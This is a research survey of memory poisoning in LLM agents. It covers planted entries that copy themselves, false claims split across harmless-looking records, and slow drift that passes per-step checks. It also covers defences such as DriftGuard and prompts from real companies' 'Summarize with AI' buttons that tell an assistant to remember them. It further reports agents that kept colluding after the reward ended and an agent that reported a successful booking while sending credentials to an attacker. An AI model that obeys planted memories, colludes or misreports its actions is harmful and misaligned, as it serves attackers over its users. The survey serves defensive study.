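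The table gives results for the single-application series, in which the agent used GPT-5.6-Luna and the text was not tuned to the memory system. For each memory system, 709 sessions followed the first contact.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Agent acted, given retrieval | Later-task reach | Trajectory reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
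| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time. Mem0 did so less often, probably because its fact extraction can lose an instruction.

The systems differed more in what they retrieved. A-MEM searches notes that contain much of the original session. Memora stores extracted facts with links to the sessions they came from, so retrieving a harmless fact can also retrieve the planted text. In one case, Memora's search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the text, but one of the seven sessions linked to them did. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search did not return it.

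The agent usually didn't act on the planted text, even when it was retrieved. In four systems, the agent acted on it in about one in four of the sessions where it was retrieved, and in Mem0 about one in seven. The rate was nearly the same for A-MEM and Graphiti, so A-MEM's much higher reach into later tasks comes almost entirely from retrieving the text more often.

Letta's two reach figures are nearly equal, so the entry affected few runs but a large share of the sessions in them. Graphiti's entries affected more runs, but only a few sessions in each. An operator who spot-checks a few sessions would be more likely to miss the effect in Graphiti.

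Entries that the researchers tuned to each memory system did better, with a trajectory reach of 30.1% to 71.0% and a later-task reach of 9.3% to 46.3%. In Letta, tuning raised retrieval only from 65% to 72%, but it raised the share of retrieved entries that the agent acted on from 24% to 64%.

Tuning also shows why first-session success is a poor guide to later harm. The agent obeyed untuned text in 21% to 25% of first sessions, more often than in later ones. With tuned text, later-task reach was higher than first-session success in all five systems. In A-MEM, first-session success fell from 25% to 19% while later-task reach rose from 21% to 44%. A developer who tested only the first session would have concluded that the tuned text was less dangerous.

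Yang and colleagues tried the same tuned entries on three other models, with mixed results. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned planted content in 38% of later sessions, but the agent acted on it in fewer than 1%. With Memora, the same model acted on the entry at least once in 85% of runs. A company therefore can't judge its exposure from the model or the memory system alone.

### How an entry makes copies of itself

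When an agent acts on a planted entry, for example by sending $10 to the attacker's account, the action becomes part of that session's history, and the memory system may save it as a new entry. MemoryDojo excludes retrieved memories from the record it saves, so new copies come from what the agent said, did or read during the session.

With untuned text, the memory systems returned only original entries in 60% to 82% of the sessions where planted content came back, only copies in 1% to 8%, and both in 13% to 32%. Copies therefore came back, alone or with originals, in 18% to 40% of these sessions. Deleting only the original entry just before one of the sessions with copies would have left a copy in place.

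Between 37% and 63% of tuned entries had copies. These entries also led to more action, which creates more records to save. More records may in turn lead to more action. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries that agree can make an instruction look like an established requirement. For example, a note that the packaging supplier is the sole approved source would look more credible next to five accurate records of orders placed because of that note.

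### Later sessions, other tasks and fuller stores

The mixed series show how long an entry lasts and whether it affects unrelated work. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they used tuned text in these series, but the results suggest they did. In Letta, for example, the agent acted on 66% of the entries it retrieved for tasks in the target application, close to the 64% for tuned text in the single-application series.

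In four systems, later-task reach was lower from the 31st session onwards than in the first ten sessions after contact. In Letta, it stayed at around 15% and retrieval stayed above 50%, which fits with Letta's always-loaded core memory. For an agent that places one order a week, 60 sessions would take more than a year.

The next table gives later-task reach in the mixed series, first by type of task and then for all tasks, with and without earlier history in the store.

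| Memory system | Tasks in the target application | Tasks in other applications | All tasks | All tasks, with earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

An entry meant for banking occasionally made the agent transfer money while it was working on something else. A-MEM retrieved the planted content in 66% of unrelated tasks, compared with 82% of tasks in the target application. The difference was larger in how often the agent acted on a retrieved entry, which was 27% of the time in the target application and 5% elsewhere. The model seems to ignore much of the irrelevant content that the memory search returns.

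That offers little protection to an agent with a narrow job. Nearly every request to the packaging agent is about packaging, so a note about the approved supplier would almost always be relevant.

Earlier conversation history weakened the attack more. Yang and colleagues filled the store with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, roughly 500 messages, before the agent met the planted text. The insertion rate hardly changed, but the retrieval rate fell from 70% to 38% in A-MEM and from 74% to 44% in Memora. The planted entry now competed with many others for a limited number of places in the search results.

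Letta changed the most, with the entry affecting 38% of runs without the history and none of 124 with it. It was the only system in which the entry had no effect when the store was full, although it was also the one in which an entry lasted longest when the store began empty. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory, so the planted content rarely got a permanent place.

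Even with the history in place, the entry changed the agent's behaviour at least once in 45% of Memora runs and 31% of A-MEM runs. The agents completed nearly as many legitimate tasks as they did without the attack, so a user might not notice it from the quality of the work.

Timing also mattered in the single-application series. Planting tuned text halfway through instead of at the start cut later-task reach from 46% to 7% in Letta and from 44% to 32% in A-MEM, but raised it from 21% to 25% in Mem0. So in most of these systems, an agent is easiest to influence while its memory is nearly empty.

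### Why some studies report much higher rates

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, got GPT-5.5 to store a false memory in 99.8% of attempts. In this attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, a document or webpage leads an assistant to save an invented fact about its user, and the memory stays dormant until a later conversation makes it relevant. Their tests combined passages from 15 kinds of source, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation, and 200 were meant to change how an agent uses its tools.

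The 99.8% figure comes from conditions that favour the attacker, with tuned text, conversational memories, and a model that itself decides what to save. Under otherwise identical conditions, a simpler attack that put the claim in a fake user review succeeded 4.2% of the time. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, the tuned text succeeded 75.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harder to influence, saving 64.2% of the conversational memories and only 6.5% of those aimed at actions.

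The surrounding software accounts for part of these differences. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in setups modelled on those of Claude and Gemini, it saved fewer false memories. They also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked, so this test confirms that the products are vulnerable but doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

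Their other main result is that when a false memory had been retrieved on a related task, agents took the intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. On unrelated tasks, the range was 6% to 17%. Memories meant to influence actions were also retrieved more often on related tasks (94% to 98%) than on unrelated ones (13% to 18%).

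When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all three stages, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. The 3% is probably the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely saved such memories.

Even so, an agent that retrieved a relevant false memory acted on it far more often here than in MemoryDojo, where the rate for untuned text was about one in four. This is probably because these memories resembled useful background. A stored preference for uploading exported files to a certain server fits a request to export a file. An instruction to send $10 to a stranger has nothing to do with most banking requests, so the agent has more reason to ignore it.

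High success rates at separate stages can also be misleading, because changes that help at one stage can hurt at another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested four published attacks on four memory systems. Later searches found the attack text 93.1% of the time when they placed it directly in the store, but only 77.9% of the time when the memory system wrote its own version first, because the rewriting removed some of the wording that matched later requests. Changing the text to make it easier to retrieve also reduced the share of successful writes from 59.4% to 47.3%.

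How an agent loads its memory also matters. Dash and colleagues ran MPBench, their set of 3,240 test cases, on the agents OpenClaw and HERMES. On average, the agents stored the planted content in 50.46% of cases, and 41.05% of the stored entries changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session. Dash and colleagues call these rates attack success and retrieval success. In MemoryDojo's terms, the first is insertion and the second is closer to action after insertion.

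The two agents behind these averages differed greatly. OpenClaw stored 34.25% of the planted content, and 17.40% of what it stored had an effect later. HERMES stored 66.67%, and 64.70% of that had an effect later. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives a success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Part of the gap comes from HERMES's always-loaded memory, which OpenClaw lacks. HERMES also saves more freely, which matters most when the planted content is a plain statement with no instruction, like the false claim about the sole approved supplier. HERMES stored 64.50% of such statements and OpenClaw stored 8.33%. The statements were both stored and later used in about 27% of cases on HERMES and fewer than 1% on OpenClaw.

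Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and other models may behave differently. Each case also had only one follow-up session, on a related subject, so MPBench measures whether an entry can affect later behaviour but not how long the effect lasts.

### Invented records of past success

Agents that learn from experience often look up similar tasks that went well. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, tested what happens when some of those successes are invented. Their data-analysis agent used GPT-4o and could run code it found in documents. They gave it a document whose code created a store of 110 records. Of these, 100 described sound methods, and ten presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks, as approved practice.

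Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. Its memory search returned 48 records in total, and 23 of them (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the store. The agent combined the results of two search methods, so a planted record could be returned if it matched a request under either one.

Srivastava and He argue that the agent then imitates the bad examples, but they counted only how often those examples were retrieved. They also wrote the good records themselves, and the bad examples might have been retrieved less often from a store built up through real work.

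Dash and colleagues provide some evidence about imitation, because one of their attack types plants an invented record of a successful task. OpenClaw stored 31.67% of these records, and 11.72% of those it stored changed its later behaviour. HERMES stored 73.33%, and 35.45% of those changed its later behaviour. Agents sometimes copy successes that never happened, but in these tests most of the records they stored did not change their behaviour.

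### Reaching other users through a shared store

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called MINJA on agents whose users share a memory store. The attacker is an ordinary user whose requests lead the agent to save misleading records of its own reasoning. For example, when another user asks about a particular patient, the records could make a medical agent look up a different patient's data.

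Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answered exam questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later requests on the targeted subject led the agent to reason as the attacker intended. Later work adopted these rates as a standard reference, but the test conditions favored the attacker. The memory store began with at most four honest records, and the attacker sent 10 or 15 requests for each target, so the rates reflect more than a single planted entry.

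Dong and colleagues varied the number of honest requests. On one medical dataset, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as that number rose from 25 to 100. On another medical dataset and in the shop, the rate stayed above 80%. They suggest that the first dataset's requests were short and similar to one another, which made the malicious records less likely to stand out in a search.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much steeper fall. They attacked a medical agent with an empty memory store, then repeated the attack with six honest records already present, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama agent still accepted almost every malicious record, but it didn't follow them when it also retrieved the honest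 ones.

Increasing the number of records retrieved from three to ten made the attack work again, with success rates of 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% for Llama. Retrieving more records gives an agent more relevant experience to draw on, but it also lets in entries that would otherwise have ranked too low.

The results from Sunil and colleagues are a reason to doubt that MINJA's original rates apply to a busy system, but they aren't conclusive. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and two small models, and their attacker sent two to four requests instead of 15. Their agent also judged similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one request into another, while Dong and colleagues mostly compared meaning.

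Both studies suggest that, for the packaging agent, relevant honest notes matter more than the size of the store. Ten accurate notes about a rival supplier's prices might crowd out a planted claim. But if the agent has only bought from one supplier, it has no such notes.

### A counterpart that comes back

In most of these experiments, the attacker makes only one attempt. The researchers may tune the text beforehand, but nobody checks later whether the entry still works. Even MINJA's attacker, who sends many requests, follows a fixed sequence and finishes before the test of later behaviour begins. Yang and colleagues leave repeated planting within one run to future work, and only a few studies of slower drift have begun to look at influence that builds over many contacts.

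A supplier sees every order, so it can tell whether the agent still treats it as the only approved source. If orders stopped, it could repeat the claim in its next invoice. The decline that Yang and colleagues measured over 30 or more sessions may therefore overstate how quickly such influence fades in a continuing relationship. But a manufacturer that noticed a strange order might correct the agent's notes, which no user in MemoryDojo does.

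The attacks also mostly aim at things a judge can identify, such as a payment, a message or a recommendation. An entry that led the packaging agent to open each negotiation 2% higher would make the supplier money every week, but it would be much harder to detect in these tests because each session would look like a normal purchase.

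## Can many harmless-looking pieces add up to steering?

In most of those experiments, each planted entry contained a complete instruction or false claim. A counterpart can also try to steer an agent with a large amount of material that contains neither. If the packaging supplier mentions rising material costs in every weekly message, no single message gives the agent much reason to pay more, but a year of them might.

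### Views that shift during long conversations

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether ordinary text can change a model's answers. They asked a model a question, gave it a long task that filled its context window with related text, and then asked the same question again. Before and after the long task, they also gave it small jobs in which it had to pick a tool or action that implied one side of the issue. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, would count as support for veganism.

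Two of the tasks involved deliberate argument. In the debate task, two models took opposite sides for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer with a single technique, such as supplying information or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which Geng and colleagues picked because one model complied and the other refused.

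In the other two tasks, the model either read up to 80,000 words on political topics and figures or researched them on the web, with nobody arguing with it. It answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control before and after.

Each table cell gives the share of answers that changed, then the share of actions that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the information technique.

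| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
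| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed almost three-quarters of its answers after persuasion and more than half after debate. When asked for a position on a scale from 0 to 100, it moved about 29 points away from its original side in both cases. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answers much less often than GPT-5, but changed its actions about as often.

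Reading had a smaller effect, which was largest for Grok 4 when the texts came from the opposing side. Research had the smallest effect on answers, perhaps because a model that chooses its own sources comes across more than one side. Research affected actions more than answers. Grok 4's actions changed more than twice as often as its answers, so anyone who checked it by asking for its opinion would have missed much of the change.

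The timing of the changes supports the same conclusion. Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the change in the models' answers came early, while their actions kept shifting further as the conversation went on. Reading more of two conservative texts, up to 80,000 tokens, generally led to a larger shift, whereas any shift from two progressive texts usually came near the start.

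Language models answer with some randomness, so a few answers would change even if a model were asked the same question twice in a row. After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to political survey questions, which suggests that randomness explains little of its shift on safety queries. However, political survey questions may get steadier answers than safety queries on which models already disagree.

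These models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The text also stayed in the context window throughout, so no memory system had to store or retrieve it. A memory system might keep only a short summary of a debate, which could weaken the effect by dropping the arguments, or could preserve the new conclusion without the objections to it.

### When a change of view has a good reason

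Some of the information that moved GPT-5 may have been a good reason to reconsider, and comparing its answers before and after can't separate good reasons from mere pressure. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this distinction. It calls a change in a user's view revision if new evidence caused it, and drift if the view changed only because the model kept nudging the user.

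The benchmark contains 2,400 series of conversations, each with 10 to 50 sessions, on health, politics, personal values and products. From one session to the next, the user's view may stay the same, change in response to evidence, contradict an earlier statement, or come under pressure without new evidence. After each session, human annotators scored the user's position on several points from −1 to +1, using a log of any new facts.

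One of the measures tests how well an agent follows a justified change. For a single point, it is approximately

accuracy = 1 − |agent's estimate − new position| ÷ |old position − new position|

Suppose new research lowers a user's confidence in a treatment from 0.8 to 0.2. An agent that now puts it at 0.35 scores 0.75, and an agent that still puts it at 0.8 scores zero.

Myakala and colleagues tracked users' beliefs, while the concern with the supplier is that the agent itself may drift. The distinction between revision and drift still applies, but it is harder to draw. The annotators could draw it because they had a separate record of the evidence. In the packaging agent's notes, most of the evidence comes from the supplier, which is also applying the pressure.

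### Does drift level off?

Influence that grows with exposure may still have a limit. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) followed three small and medium-sized open models through conversations of up to about ten turns. They measured each model's divergence from a reference model, GPT-4.1, which is how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ.

In one test, the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone while a user pressed it, more strongly each turn, to be conversational and add personal anecdotes. In another, it played a shop or airline customer with a fixed goal. Divergence fluctuated in both tests but did not keep climbing. Reminders of the original goal usually lowered it, though it sometimes rose again afterwards.

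Dongre and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

D_t is the divergence at turn t, and g is the model's systematic tendency to move from that level. η_t is a limited random disturbance, and δ_t is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder. To estimate where the process settles, they fitted a straight line to the turn-by-turn changes:

average change = a + b × D

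If b is negative, divergence tends to move toward an equilibrium at D = −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

In a made-up example with a = 4 and b = −0.2, the equilibrium is 20. Random disturbances push the divergence up in some turns and down in others, so they largely cancel out. Reminders that take off 0.5 a turn on average lower the equilibrium to 17.5. A persistent counterpart that adds 0.5 a turn raises it to 22.5, and one that adds 2 a turn raises it to 30. The divergence still levels off, but the counterpart has some control over the level it reaches.

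If b is zero, nothing pulls the agent back and every push adds to the last. Persistent memory could make b zero when an agent treats its own past as the standard. For example, once the packaging agent has accepted a higher price and recorded it in its notes, it treats that price as normal. Reminding it to pay a fair price would not help much, because its idea of a fair price comes from the same notes.

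The writing test is some evidence against this worry, because divergence levelled off even though the user pushed in one direction throughout. But the test lasted only eight turns, and levelling off doesn't mean that the model stayed close to its instructions. Divergence averaged about 17.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and about 0.7 for GPT-4.1, though part of that gap is due to their being different models.

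The negative slope is also weaker evidence of a pull back towards the goal than it seems. If divergence just varied at random around a fixed level, a lower reading would usually follow a high one, and the same calculation would give a negative slope. Such random variation would fit the finding that drift did not grow in these conversations, but we could learn little from it about how a model responds to months of pressure.

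Geng and colleagues' results fit this picture better than they first appear to. GPT-5's and Claude 4 Sonnet's answers stopped changing fairly early, but they had already changed a lot by then, and the models' actions had not settled after ten rounds.

### Harmless records that combine

A counterpart can also deliberately divide a false claim among several memory entries. *MemIncept* describes such an attack and explains that effective entries tend to look malicious, while harmless-looking ones tend to have less effect on their own. Several harmless-looking entries that support one another may avoid both problems.

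Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this with 1,227 cases and ten models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5. Some cases plant one openly harmful record. Others spread the harmful content over several records that each look plausible. In one example, an agent reads in three separate remarks that a company has two places to run its software, that the newer one is faster, and that the newer one is at a particular address, which belongs to the attacker. A third group of cases plants a single record that has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly financial report.

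The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted, averaged over the models.

| Defence | One harmful record | Several plausible records | One dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge before storing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Retrieval that favours reliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
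| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Among attacks that would otherwise have worked, the consistency check stopped about nine in ten of those that used one harmful record, but just over half of those that used several. A check that examines one record at a time will find little wrong when each record is plausible.

Favouring reliable sources during retrieval had almost the opposite effect, barely affecting single records but cutting the success of combined ones by two-thirds. Combined attacks are vulnerable here because they usually work only if the memory system returns all the pieces together. If it returned each of three pieces 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would return all three only 34% of the time.

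Gao and colleagues traced where the combined attacks failed against a defence that screened new records. In 38.6% of cases, the system stored the pieces but did not retrieve them all. When it retrieved them all, they changed the agent's response 83.6% of the time. An agent with a narrow job is again more exposed, because a search for one piece is likely to find the others.

A much smaller test had a higher success rate. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested the agent OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, against a claim that the attacker had split across several memory entries. Without a defence, this attack succeeded in all 15 runs, and a second attack, which planted several entries that seemed to confirm one another, succeeded in 11 of 15. Both attacks failed in every run when the system kept low-trust memories from setting policy. All the runs used one task, so they show that a split claim can work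 reliably, but not how often it would work on other tasks.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention MemCollusion, another attack on OpenClaw that combines innocuous fragments into a harmful group. In such attacks, "harmless" mostly means that a record raises no suspicion when read alone. The address in Gao and colleagues' example doesn't belong to the company, and a list of the company's real servers would expose it. Such a list wouldn't help against extortion or other staged experience, because every record there is true.

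### Changes too small to notice one at a time

Influence can also be spread over time, with each step close to normal. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* is a first-hand account of research at the University of Calgary. The author and Hadis Karimipour examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift.

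Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could pass checks of individual steps, and their effects appeared only later. The article gives no detection rates for the four types, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

The packaging agent shows how such a check can fail. Suppose the supplier raises its price by 0.5% a week, and the manufacturer's software flags any weekly rise of more than 2%. The software never raises an alarm, but after 52 weeks the price has risen 30%, from €10.80 to about €14.00. A second rule that flags any price at least 10% above the first one would catch this in week 20.

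That rule works only if the original price is stored where the agent's updates can't change it. If the agent merges its weekly notes into a line about the usual recent price, it loses the original price it needs to see the trend.

### Tracing a decision back to a memory

A record's wording can be a poor guide to its effect. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that retrieves five memories while booking a flight. One looks suspicious but has no effect. The harm comes from a routine-looking memory that supplies an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the user's credentials there while reporting a successful booking.

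The direct way to find the responsible memory is to replay the task. The software starts from a saved point just before the agent acts and continues the task twice, once with the original memories and once with a single memory altered and everything else the same. A language model alters the memory by removing anything that looks like a harmful instruction or association and keeping the useful facts.

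Pan and colleagues then compare the two runs on four yes-or-no questions: whether the agent's next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a task that had failed now succeeded. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority answer to each question. The four answers together make up their memory drift score. Despite its name, the score measures the effect of one memory on one decision, not gradual change over many sessions.

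This method is slow because each memory needs its own replay. In the tests, the agent retrieved four memories at a time, so each decision required one original run and four altered ones. Repeating each of these three times makes 15 runs, and every run has to continue to the end of the task. Testing combinations of memories would take far longer, because four memories form 6 pairs, and ten form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 groups.

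DriftGuard avoids most of this delay by doing the replays in advance. Pan and colleagues used the results to train a smaller language model, which estimates the four answers from the task, the history so far and the retrieved memories. If any estimate exceeds a threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory before the agent acts. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6 to 17 seconds for three other defences. Replaying the tasks directly would have taken about 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

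DriftGuard detected memories that had caused drift much better than chance, but it missed many of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, Pan and colleagues set it to flag 10% of the memories that had caused no drift. At that setting, it caught 67% of the memories that had caused drift when tested on data from Dong and colleagues' attack, and 55% on MPBench, the set of cases from Dash and colleagues. The best competing method, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, caught 40% on MPBench.

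Only about 4% of the retrieved memories in the MPBench data had caused drift. Out of 1,000 memories, DriftGuard would flag about 23 of the 41 responsible ones and miss 18. It would also flag about 96 others, so a person reviewing the flags would find only about one in five correct.

DriftGuard did better as an automatic defence. In nine combinations of attack and benchmark, attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time without a defence and 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. The agent also completed more of its legitimate tasks. The benchmarks differed from those in the detection tests, but DriftGuard may have done better partly because it used very low thresholds and rewrote memories on slight suspicion. A mistaken rewrite often does little damage if it keeps the useful facts. But task success collapsed when Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold so far that the system rewrote nearly everything.

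### What testing one memory at a time can miss

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that altering one memory at a time does not capture interactions between memories. Gao and colleagues propose a measure of such interactions, which also shows which kinds a one-at-a-time test is likely to miss. For two memories, A and B, it is

interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

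The table gives three simple cases, in which an effect of 1 means that the harmful behaviour stops completely.

| How the memories work | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When the harm needs both memories, removing either one stops it, so testing memories one at a time would show that both contribute. Gao and colleagues' combined attacks tended to follow this pattern, with an average interaction of 0.18 on their scoring scale. Removing all the planted pieces together turned 88.9% of the harmful responses back into correct ones.

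The test fails when either memory is enough on its own, because removing just one changes nothing and so neither appears to matter. This is a practical concern because Yang and colleagues found that planted entries often produce copies of themselves. If an agent retrieves a false note about the approved supplier along with a copy it wrote in its own words, both could be recorded in DriftGuard's training data as having no effect.

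In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents built on recent models learned to collude when it was rewarded and continued after the reward ended. The researchers removed one part of the agents' memory at a time, such as their past messages, saved reasons for their verdicts, or private reflections. Collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and memory part, but it ended in all three models when the researchers wiped both agents' memories.

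The DeepSeek model kept colluding almost 100% of the time whichever part of its memory the researchers removed. Testing one part at a time would have suggested that no part mattered, although the memory as a whole clearly did. GPT-6-Luna depended more on particular records. It stopped colluding entirely without its past messages and colluded 26% of the time without its saved reasons. Without both its saved reasons and its private reflections, it colluded 3% of the time. The researchers removed whole categories of memory, so these results don't show how many individual entries are needed to sustain the collusion.

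### Learning also changes behaviour

A detector could test every combination of memories and measure how much they changed a decision, but that wouldn't show whether the change was a good one. An agent should learn from experience, so a note that a supplier delivers late ought to affect its next order.

In DriftGuard, much of that judgement comes from the model that alters memories for the replays. It removes what looks harmful and keeps what looks useful, and Pan and colleagues discard comparisons where it fails to do so. This suits a memory that contains a false payment address. But an accurate note about staged early deliveries contains nothing that looks harmful, so the replay would probably match the original and the note would get a low score.

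Making an agent more resistant to change can also make it miss changes it should accept. Myakala and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that those that adapted strongly to users were poor at resisting drift. Models that kept closer to the facts resisted drift better but missed well-founded changes of mind. No model did well at both. These are older models, and the test concerns users' opinions, but a buying agent faces a similar choice. If it gives little weight to new prices, a supplier will have more trouble steering it, but it will also respond slowly when the market really changes.

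The rule that flags a 10% rise in the price of packaging has the same limitation. It would flag the increase whether the supplier was testing the agent's tolerance or paying more for cardboard, and the agent's notes would look the same in either case. Quotes from other suppliers could help tell the two apart. Other lessons in the agent's memory, such as whether this supplier will keep its promises on a much larger order, are harder to check from outside.

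## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Companies have tried to plant entries in the memories of real assistants, and security researchers have shown that planted entries can work in products people use. There is no good public evidence so far that such an entry changed what anyone bought, or that anyone has gradually steered an agent through real dealings with it.

### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember

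The best field evidence comes from Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, a February 2026 post by the company's security researchers. They reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

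The prompts were typically attached to a website button labelled "Summarize with AI". Most major assistants accept links that prefill the user's message, so one click opens the assistant with a request to summarize the page and remember the company behind it. The reader gets the summary they wanted. Because the text arrives in the user's input box, even an assistant that took instructions only from its user could accept it.

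Some prompts contained only an instruction to treat a site as a source worth citing. The most aggressive ones added a full sales pitch, with product features and selling points. Several promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do serious harm, and one came from a security vendor. Microsoft found only real businesses behind the prompts, not hackers or scammers. The packaging supplier could do the same by adding a summary button to its price list, with a prompt for the manufacturer's assistant to remember the supplier as the best source of packaging.

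### Why companies do it

Companies have the same motive here as they had for manipulating search results. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* compares the practice to link farms and fake reviews, which spread once a higher ranking was worth money. Unlike an advertisement, a memory entry can keep influencing recommendations without further payment.

Planting an entry takes so little effort that it could be worthwhile even with a very low success rate. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people click a company's button, 2% of their assistants save the entry, and one in ten of those users later asks for a recommendation in the company's field. The entry would be in memory when 20 users asked for recommendations. For a firm that sells expensive business software, a single extra sale could justify the effort.

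Companies don't have to write the links themselves. Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools such as CiteMET, a free code package that adds the buttons to a website. An earlier version of Microsoft's post also named AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links. Promoters call these tools a "growth hack" and promise a better chance of being cited in future answers. There are website plugins too, so a marketing department could adopt the practice without thinking of it as an attack.

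According to Search Engine Journal, Google has clarified that its rules against search spam also cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. That may deter companies that depend on Google for visitors, but Google can't remove an entry that another firm's assistant has already saved to memory.

### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft counted different prompts, not successful attacks. In its post, it doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved an entry, or how many later recommendations changed. One prompt might have been in a single newsletter or in thousands of emails.

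The study also covered only links sent by email, so it would have missed a button whose link nobody emailed. The count of 31 companies is therefore best read as a minimum for how many were trying this, and it is little evidence of how well it worked.

On that question, Microsoft reports only that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. It could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. It credits no single change, but lists filters for known attack patterns, a separation between user instructions and outside content, and settings that show users what Copilot has stored. The post includes a picture of a saved memory entry, but the website in it is fictional. The post also tells a fictional story about a finance chief whose assistant recommends a cloud provider because of a button she clicked weeks earlier.

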